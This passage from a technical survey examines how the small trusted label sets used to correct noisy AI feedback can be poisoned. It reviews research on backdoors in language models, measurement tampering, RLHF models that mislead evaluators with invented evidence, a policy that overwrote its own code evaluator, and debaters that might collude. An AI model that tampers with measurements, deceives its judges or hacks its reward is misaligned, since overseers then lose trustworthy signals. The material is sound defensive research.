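| Decide whether to pool biased untrusted data | s²/b² | With a bias of 5 points, pooling stops helping at about 100 trusted labels |

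## How the trusted set can be poisoned

Every correction based on a trusted set treats the set's labels as correct. An attacker who can falsify a few of those labels, or choose which items go into the set, can therefore change how a developer treats the whole untrusted set.

### The leverage of a few labels

Suppose a developer estimates μ, the rate at which annotators reject good answers, from 20 trusted good answers. Annotators rejected two of them, so the estimate is 10%. An attacker then replaces two of the accepted answers with bad ones falsely labelled good. Annotators had rightly rejected both bad answers, but those rejections now count as errors, so the estimate rises to four in 20, or 20%.

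The developer applies that rate to every untrusted label. If annotators approved 55% of 100,000 answers and ν is 30%, the developer would estimate that 42% of the answers are good with the correct μ, but 50% with the false one. To produce the same 50% estimate by tampering with the untrusted labels, the attacker would have to change 5,000 rejections to approvals.

The Gold Loss Correction of Hendrycks and colleagues reduces the effect of poisoning by averaging predicted probabilities instead of counting errors. If the first network gives good answers a 90% chance of approval and bad ones 30%, two bad answers among the 20 lower the average from 90% to 84%. Each answer contributes a twentieth of the average, so two can never shift it by more than 10 points.

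Learning to Reweight has a similar weakness, because it weights each untrusted example by comparing its gradient with the average trusted gradient. Suppose the trusted set holds 20 similar good answers, and the model gives each a 95% probability of being good. A correct label contributes a gradient of 0.05 and a false one contributes 0.95 in the opposite direction, so one false label cancels the other 19. Two false labels reverse the average. The method then gives all the weight to similar untrusted answers with false labels and none to those with correct labels.

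In this case the damage is limited. As the model becomes less confident, the gradients from the correct labels grow, and the average gradient reaches zero when the prediction has fallen to 90%, the share of trusted labels that are correct. But if the two false labels are the only trusted examples of their kind, there are no correct labels to offset their gradients.

Charikar and colleagues' guarantees for semi-verified learning also assume that every verified example is genuine. If a developer uses 19 labels to choose among four candidate reward models and rejects any candidate that contradicts a label, one false label can eliminate the right candidate. Picking the candidate that agrees with the most labels is safer. With 205 labels, a candidate that agrees with 90% of them leads one that agrees with 70% by 41 labels. Each falsified label narrows that lead by at most two, so an attacker would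 have to falsify at least 21 to put the worse candidate ahead.

### Routes into the trusted set

A compromised expert can mislabel items on purpose. If they mislabel items on only one topic and label the rest carefully, their overall accuracy will look excellent.

Honest experts may also rely on contaminated material, such as an answer key copied from a website that outsiders can edit. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domains it linked to. Two experts who consult the same altered reference will make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

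The model in training may supply some of the labels, for example when a hurried expert asks it for a verdict. Suppose 20% of the answers that a verifier accepts are wrong. If the experts auditing those answers copied a quarter of their labels from the model, and the model always endorsed its own answers, they would find only 15% wrong. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023) describes an extreme version with ordinary training data. A developer generates the data with a compromised language model, and the new model learns the hidden behaviour before any outside participant joins. Defences that look for unusual participants therefore miss it.

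The choice of comparisons can poison the trusted set even when every label is correct. If the person selecting them leaves out cases where the shorter answer is better, gradient methods can miss a bias towards longer answers, and rechecking the labels will reveal no mistakes.

### Tests with contaminated trusted sets

The most direct evidence comes from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022). *META-SIFT* added some poisoned images to the supposedly clean set that each of five defences relies on. Four of the defences target backdoors, which are hidden behaviours switched on by a trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture. The fifth is Meta-Weight-Net.

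| Defence and measure | No defence or guessing | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set | Bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images caught | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD: AUC for recognising backdoored models | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse: attacks that still succeed | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU: attacks that still succeed | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 of 1,000 |
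| Meta-Weight-Net: accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 of 100 |

The detector did far worse than guessing after a single bad image, presumably because all the poisoned images shared a trigger and the detector learned from that one image to treat the trigger as harmless. Han and colleagues say all five defences collapsed with less than 1% contamination, but only I-BAU's trusted set was less than 1% contaminated. Meta-Weight-Net, the method closest to reward correction, held up much better and still beat uncorrected training by 12 points with a fifth of its trusted labels wrong. An attacker who concentrated the false labels on one kind of case could probably do more harm to those cases without lowering average accuracy much.

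Inspection does not reliably keep bad items out. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies. Each inspected 1,000 small photographs, including 100 altered by one of 16 attacks. The inspectors missed 8% of the altered items when the attack changed only labels, and more than 86% when it changed the image slightly and left the label correct. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. If a developer kept everything they passed, the share of altered items would fall from 10% to about 1% for the label-only attack, but only to 9.5% for the attack that left labels correct. Readers may notice a strange phrase in a text more easily than a few changed pixels, so these miss rates may not apply to language feedback.

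META-SIFT tries to find a clean set automatically by looking for a split in which a model trained on one part of the data does badly on the other, assuming that poisoned examples follow a different pattern. It weights examples much as Meta-Weight-Net does, but without trusted labels, and keeps the highest-weighted ones in each class. Under a wide range of attacks, the chosen sets contained no poisoned examples. But the method assumes that most of the data are clean, and it may favour typical examples over the rare ones that a trusted set also needs.

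### Attacks on ordinary training data

Most research on poisoning concerns ordinary training data, not trusted sets. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) presents a simulation of a dishonest annotator in RLHF. The researchers altered some of Anthropic's comparisons so that the more harmful answer was labeled as preferred whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt, then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

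Altering 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212) lowered the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger word was present. Without the word, accuracy held up even when 10% of the data were poisoned, so a normal validation set would not have revealed the attack. Training the policy to show the behaviour required poisoning about 5% of the data, though less was enough when training ran longer or the attack covered a single topic.

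Later estimates of how much data an attacker must corrupt vary with the method of attack. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study that planted backdoors through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, and another that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels, chosen for their effect. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also study attackers who can only flip labels in an existing dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that attackers who add new comparisons may need a large number of them.

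A model can also learn a poisoned preference without fully acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured answers with a negative stance towards AI. After DPO, the models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to their own answers to new prompts. Clean data can also undo some attacks. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO on clean comparisons deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning, although the clean data was a full preference dataset, not a small trusted set.

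In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

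These were narrow behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the later stages of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since tested whether a backdoor for harmful computer commands survives. In one test of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the trigger worked 0.8% of the time after pretraining, 8.7% after fine-tuning, 8.7% after DPO and 4.8% after GRPO. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but later training clearly did not remove the backdoor.

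The results of Souly and colleagues show why a developer cannot rely on a fixed number of random checks, although they do not show how many false items would corrupt a trusted set. If 250 false items are enough, they make up 0.25% of a dataset of 100,000, and about 1,200 random checks would probably find one. In a dataset of ten million, the developer would need about 120,000 checks.

### A trusted root in federated learning

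In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client sends a server a proposed change to the model's parameters, and the server combines the proposals. A malicious client can send anything. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean "root dataset" of its own, with 100 examples by default. In each round, the server does the following:

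1. Train on the root dataset to get a reference change.
2. Score each client's change by its cosine similarity to the reference, which measures how closely the directions match, and replace negative scores with zero.
3. Rescale each client's change to the length of the reference.
4. Average the rescaled changes, weighted by their scores.

The scoring resembles Learning to Reweight, with clients in place of examples. The rescaling stops a client from dominating the average with a very large change.

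Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with 20 malicious clients out of 100. Its error rate stayed between 18% and 20% under five attacks, including one designed against it, compared with 16% for plain averaging without an attack. Two defences that use no trusted data had much higher error rates, up to 82% for taking the median of the clients' changes and up to 72% for a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values. The root dataset was not enough by itself, since training on it alone gave 21% error on handwritten digits, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

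All of this depends on the root dataset being representative. Cao and colleagues kept the labels correct but drew more of the examples from one class. The table shows error rates on two ten-class datasets, where random guessing gives a 90% error rate.

| Share of root dataset from one class | 10% (balanced) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
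| Digits, attack designed against FLTrust | 4% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, attack designed against FLTrust | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% |

At a share of 80%, training on CIFAR-10 failed even without an attacker. In tests for *AGRAMPLIFIER* (2023), FLTrust failed at 40% under a different attack, while a version that amplifies the differences between honest and malicious changes worked with up to 90%. *XFED* (2026) also found that a skewed root dataset lowered accuracy without an attack and increased the damage from one. The harm from a skewed set can range from none to severe, depending on the task. In tests for *martFL* (2023), FLTrust with a skewed set reached about 87% accuracy on pictures of clothing but only 10 to 14% on CIFAR.

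Researchers also disagree about whether a server can get such data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) argues that a server coordinating many personal devices often has no labelled data, and that collecting some would undermine the privacy that motivates federated learning. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider had already trained on its own clean data and could keep 1,000 images. Language model developers are usually closer to that provider's situation, since they can pay experts to label their models' outputs.

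### Protecting the trusted set

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider, or material from the internet, poisons the root dataset. They suggest having employees create and label it, which is affordable for 100 examples but requires trusting every employee. They also propose layers of trust, in which better-verified subsets have more influence, but leave this to future work.

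A developer can check two trusted sets against each other if different teams built them from different sources, but this works poorly when the sets are small. With 20 items in each, estimates of a 10% error rate from two unpoisoned sets will often differ by 10 points by chance. For an 80% chance of noticing that one set implies a rate of 10% and the other 20%, the developer needs about 200 items in each. Having both teams label some of the same items is more efficient, because a false label then usually produces a disagreement that a third person can examine. Neither method helps if both teams consulted the same altered reference or the same model.

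Hidden repeat items, whose answers other experts have already settled, can expose a dishonest expert as well as an inconsistent one. They work best against someone who falsifies labels widely. If an expert falsifies only the 2% of items that concern one topic, 50 repeats drawn at random have a 64% chance of including at least one item on that topic. Drawing more of the repeats from topics that an attacker would value raises that chance.

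Provenance records let a developer measure how much each person and source affects the result. In the opening example, suppose four experts contributed five answers each, one of them supplied both false items, and the two genuine errors came from the others' items. Removing that expert's answers then lowers the estimate of μ from 20% to 13%. A large change justifies rechecking those items but doesn't prove dishonesty. Records can also be false, since an expert who secretly used a model will not record it. Rando and Tramèr suggest the simpler safeguard of having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers.

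Caps limit how far any single item can move a correction. In the reweighting example, capping each trusted gradient at 0.1 would leave the false label far weaker than the other 19 combined. But the cap would also weaken a correct label when the model is confidently wrong, which is when a trusted label is most useful. Many false items can also still add up. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) trained network intrusion detectors using differential privacy, which limits each example's gradient and adds random noise. This reduced accuracy only slightly but did not mitigate the backdoor.

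Robust averages reduce the effect of extreme values, but a real error can be as extreme as a false label. Suppose the developer scores each of the 20 trusted answers 1 if annotators rejected it and 0 if they accepted it, then drops the two highest and two lowest scores. With the attacker's items included, the estimate of μ falls from 20% to 12.5%, close to the true 10%. Without an attacker, the same rule drops both real errors and gives 0%. In Gold Loss Correction, replacing the mean with the median would keep the predicted approval rate at 90% despite two bad answers, but it would also ignore a real minority of good answers that annotators usually reject.

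If checks uncover falsified items, the developer should keep them as labelled examples of an attack. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, compares each untrusted image with a small set of images that experts have verified as either clean or poisoned. It learns how to measure similarity from a separate dataset, so it has no parameters to fit to the small set. Against three kinds of triggerless attack on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the training data. SAGE relies on the experts' verdicts, and it may miss an attack unlike any in the verified set.

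Han and colleagues also found that the spread of verified clean images across classes mattered more than their number. A developer can check the spread of a trusted feedback set by comparing its mix of topics, answer lengths and difficulty with that of the policy's outputs. This needs no new labels and can reveal omissions that relabelling the existing items would not. To make deliberate omissions harder, the developer can set a minimum number of items for each topic in advance and have software draw them at random.

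## Tasks whose outcomes people cannot check

A trusted set must cover the cases that matter, and people must be able to label them correctly. On some tasks, such as judging a long research plan, neither condition holds. The trusted labels then cover only easy cases, although the policy also earns reward on hard ones.

### Why error rates from easy cases do not carry over

Suppose an audit of easy answers shows that annotators reject 10% of the good ones and approve 10% of the bad ones. They approve 60% of the hard answers, which nobody can audit. If their error rates are the same on hard answers, (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8 = 63% of those answers are good. If they still reject 10% of the good hard answers but approve half of the bad ones because those look convincing, only 25% are good. Both explanations fit every trusted label and the approval rate on hard answers, so the trusted set solves the identifiability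 problem only for easy answers. Even knowing that neither error rate exceeds 30% on hard answers would only narrow the share of good ones to between 43% and 86%.

One annotator may check whether an answer is right, while another checks whether it looks right. As long as wrong answers also look wrong, their labels agree apart from occasional mistakes by either annotator. A reward model trained on easy cases can also learn either rule.

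Loss correction can make the damage worse. Suppose that on hard tasks, annotators approve 50% of correct but dull answers and 80% of wrong but polished ones. Correcting with the error rates from easy tasks changes these figures to 50% and 88%, so the wrong answers' lead grows from 30 points to 38. J is −0.3 for these answers, but the estimate from the trusted set is 0.8.

Error rates change with difficulty. The verifier, for example, rejected far more correct answers to hard problems than to easy ones. Gupta and Joshi also cite a test in which general language models used as verifiers lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

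### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents the closest formal version of this problem. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates these measurements so that the outcome seems to have occurred when it has not. The trusted set contains only easy examples, on which the measurements are always right. The untrusted set contains harder ones, including "fake positives", where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. A detector has to separate these from real positives without training on any labelled fake positives.

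| Dataset | What the detector has to judge | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a vault after some Python code runs | The vault's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed contents | 25,000 | 8% |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | 3,825 | 13% |
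| Text properties | Whether a text meets the last condition in a list | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | 5,313 | 2% |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | The results of 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% |

In the vault dataset, for example, the code may remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock behind and change the function that prints the contents. The trusted examples include only 29 simple types of action, while the untrusted ones also include 76 harder types. For function correctness, the trusted set contains only functions of at most four lines.

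Most of the detection methods start from a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict what the tests will show, such a model may first have to work out whether the diamond is there. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, might recover that intermediate result. Roger and colleagues compared two simple baselines, namely a model fine-tuned only on the trusted set and the measurement predictor's own confidence, with five other methods:

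- A probe trained on the trusted examples alone.
- Probing for evidence of tampering, which learns to distinguish examples with contradictory measurements from trusted ones.
- Dirtiness probing, which learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real successes.
- Probing after concept erasure, which removes from the activations the direction that indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted examples.
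- Exclusion fine-tuning, which leaves some untrusted examples out when training the model's overall verdict, so that the verdict has less chance to depend on signs of tampering.

The score is the AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones, so random guessing gives 0.5. On the vault dataset, four methods beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues say in one passage that these methods fall far short of a probe trained on true labels, but in two others that they come close to it. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering worked best but was far from perfect. It also beat the baselines on text properties, though by a smaller margin than a probe trained on true labels would have. On function correctness, the baselines did better than the elaborate methods, perhaps because the model could not predict the test results well.

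The stories also show that generalising from easy cases can fail. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they ranked fakes above real successes. Random guessing would have done better, even though the trusted labels were all correct.

Contradictory measurements are useful because they are evidence of failed tampering. Suppose the outcome did not occur and the system tampers with three measurements, succeeding with each independently 80% of the time. About 51% of attempts then fake all three, and 48% leave at least one measurement that contradicts the others. If the success rate rises to 99%, only 3% leave a contradiction. The method therefore has the fewest examples to learn from when tampering succeeds most often. Roger and colleagues note that two of their datasets, text properties and function correctness, lack these traces of failed tampering. Their examples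 were also fixed, so no policy was learning to evade the detector.

Gupta and Joshi cite a more recent experiment that did include training. The policy could overwrite the program that evaluated its code, and it learned to do so in 99.9% of its outputs. The researchers used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction in the policy's activations that tracked this shortcut, then lowered the weight of outputs that scored high on it. Tampering fell to 24.9% of outputs, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. This supports the idea that a model's activations can reveal what the measurements don't show, but the researchers already knew which exploit to look for.

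### Learning from weak supervision

A capable model may still learn the right rule from imperfect labels because it can already partly do the task. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels data for a stronger one. Burns and colleagues (2023) reported that the stronger model became more accurate than the weaker one on classification tasks. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt extended the test to written answers in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025). They fine-tuned small models on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, database queries and safe replies to instructions. The small models then wrote answers to new items, and the researchers fine-tuned larger models on those answers.

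The larger models did better on all the tasks than the small models that supervised them, but they copied some of the small models' errors and did much worse than the same larger models trained on correct solutions. DPO, a form of preference training, would normally close some of that gap. It helped when the comparisons were correct, but brought little or no improvement when the small models supplied them. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the larger model learned to exploit errors in the comparisons, while a strong penalty kept it from changing enough to unlearn the mistakes it had copied.

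Iterative label refinement uses the same comparisons to repair the data:

1. Fine-tune the larger model on the unreliable solutions.
2. Have it write an alternative to each solution.
3. Ask the unreliable judge which of the two is better, and keep the winner in the dataset.
4. Fine-tune the model again on the new dataset and repeat.

Suppose 40% of the solutions are right, 50% of the alternatives are right, and errors in the two are independent. Both are right 20% of the time, and exactly one is right 50% of the time. A judge who picks the right one in 70% of those cases raises the share of right solutions from 40% to 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 55%. A judge who picks the right one in only 30% of them lowers it to 35%. The method therefore tolerates many errors in the comparisons, but it fails if wrong answers systematically persuade the judge.

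Label refinement improved on the first fine-tuned model and beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model, though both methods changed accuracy by less than ten points. It also beat DPO when people under time pressure wrote the solutions and made the comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model. Ye and colleagues conclude that unreliable feedback is better used to improve the training data than to train the policy. Their simulation is easier than the real problem in one respect, because the small supervisors had learned from correct solutions to the same kind of task, which nobody can provide when people cannot check the task.

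Newer work on policies that train on their own majority answers helps explain why a policy can still learn from poor labels. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority was wrong, most of the other wrong answers differed from it and so correctly earned nothing. Such training raised one model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. With larger training sets, however, every reward of this kind that another study tested eventually led to collapse. Majority answers are also wrong more often on harder problems. In a third study, they were wrong on 26% of MATH-500 and 73% of AIME 2024.

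### People misled by trained models

Label refinement fails when the person judging falls for persuasive wrong answers, and RLHF can produce more of those answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used either a reward model trained on people's judgments of such answers or a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two easiest tests, which resembled those that people wrote in a pilot study.

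The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the outputs, with bonuses for accuracy. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program. The table shows the results before and after RLHF. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | People's false positive rate |
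|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed after RLHF. With the task-specific reward model, the readers did worse than if they had guessed between the two options. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so laziness does not explain the result. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests on them.

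The outputs had become harder to judge. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Models trained with the true reward instead misled people much less, which suggests that flaws in the training reward caused the effect. A correction based on error rates measured before RLHF would have understated the false positive rate by 18 to 24 points, even if experts had labelled the audit perfectly.

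These tasks were hard to check quickly, but they could be checked. Three to five readers without a time limit had established the right answers, and the programming problems came with 34 tests on average. More time and better tools would presumably have helped the evaluators. The probes that Wen and colleagues tried did not help. A similar method had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.3%, but these probes were barely better than chance at detecting wrong programs from the RLHF model.

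### When an expert and a model disagree

Expert labels become a less reliable standard as models improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49, although its initial score was lower. When the specialists re-examined several of its apparent errors, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the agent's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

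When experts and a model disagree, either side may be wrong. Suppose the experts are wrong on 6% of problems and the model on 2%. Leaving aside problems that both get wrong, the experts are at fault in about three out of four disagreements. If the model is instead wrong as often as the weakest agent in the test, which solved only 21 problems, the same experts are at fault in about 4% of disagreements. A developer therefore needs to know both error rates on hard problems before treating a disagreement as evidence against either side, but those rates are unavailable when nobody can check the outcomes.

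Mistakes in expert material may be common. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists trace the causes of 308 answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. In 194 cases the question or the reference solution was faulty, and in another 95 the automatic grading had rejected a correct answer. Only 19 were the model's errors. Many of the faulty questions lacked a convention or condition that the answer depended on, so even careful relabelling could not have produced a unique answer without rewriting the question.

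If a developer had used these reference solutions as a trusted set, gradient methods would have lowered the weight of training examples that agreed with the model's correct answers. Rechecking only disagreements would have missed some faults. On four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. On CMT-Benchmark, a collection of condensed-matter problems, they reviewed all 50 questions and found 30 faulty.

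Physicists could settle these disputes by repeating the calculations. But if an expert and a model disagree about a ten-year research plan, someone who rereads the plan may only add a third opinion.

### Extending the trusted set with AI help

Some hard answers can be checked formally. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a policy's majority answer becomes the answer key only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of it. For one model, training on these answers gave an average score of 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers. But Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a model may make mistakes when translating a problem into Lean. About 15% of the answers that passed this check were wrong.

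Debate might work for questions whose answers cannot be proved. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides between them. The method relies on the judge being able to recognize a flaw once an opponent points it out. AI-assisted review relies on the same ability. A model looks for errors in an answer, and a person decides whether they are real. The developer could add the verdicts from either method to the trusted set.

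Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how models' skill at debating and judging depends on their capability. Models debated questions over three rounds while other models judged, and each model received a separate Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading judges of the wrong answer. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern, while on a fourth, skill in both roles hardly changed with capability.

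The core of the optimists' argument is that if judging improves faster than deceiving, a trusted model can supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Suppose judges have an advantage of 300 Elo points over equally capable deceivers, and the final model is 400 points more capable than the first judge. If the first judge supervises the final model directly, it is 100 points behind and has a 36% chance of success. With an intermediate model halfway, the judge is 100 points ahead at each step and has a 64% chance of success, or 41% over both steps. With four steps, the chance of success at each step rises to 76%, but all four must succeed, so the overall chance falls to 33%.

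The ratings that Engels and colleagues measured imply that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points, even with the best number of steps. A judge who guessed would succeed 50% of the time. In their three other games, which involved finding a hidden opponent, detecting backdoors in code and preventing a simulated escape, the chance of success was between 9% and 14%. These figures are extrapolated from games between models from early 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to the exact odds for current systems. But they show that an advantage for the judge at equal ability may disappear when the gap is large. The debate experiment also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

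A majority vote among several models can be barely more accurate than the best single model, even when the models have different training histories. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test in which nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. 100 people had labelled each pair. On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote reached 72.0% accuracy, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote, because many of their mistakes would have cancelled out.

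The correlation between the judges' errors explains most of the shortfall. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct labels. Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked, since 9% of them were wrong. If a developer added 800 unanimous labels to 200 perfect ones from experts, about 7% of the enlarged trusted set would be wrong, and all nine models would share those errors. Some may be errors only by Kohli's standard, which counted the majority's reading as correct even though people often disagreed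 about these sentences.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that better judges do not solve the problem. On 400 comparisons between answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three judges carried as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Adding weaker open models increased the independent information, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges alone.

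Wrong reference labels could produce some of this correlation. When a label is wrong, judges who give the right answer all appear to make the same mistake. Suppose 5% of the 400 labels were wrong and the three judges otherwise erred independently. Their measured accuracy could still be 92%, and the measured correlation would be 0.56, the value that Hossain and colleagues found. Hossain and colleagues did flip up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation, but they ran that test on the weaker judges, whose many genuine errors would hide the effect. The physics benchmarks show that such label errors are realistic. Without rechecking the disputed items, nobody can tell whether the strong judges are making the same mistakes or giving correct answers that the labels mark as wrong.

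Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small trusted set to measure which mistakes the judges share and to choose a voting rule accordingly. The set must include cases where the judges could make the same mistake. If it contains only easy items, the judges may make few errors on it, and those errors may differ from the ones they share on hard items. Even with good coverage, judges can replace only some of the true labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can more than halve the number of true labels needed.

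A developer can test AI-assisted labels on hard problems whose answers are known but withheld from everyone involved, as with the unpublished physics problems. Experts should then recheck a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. Until the labels pass this test, keeping them separate from the expert labels is safer, because a mistake the helpers share then cannot enter the standard used to judge the helpers.
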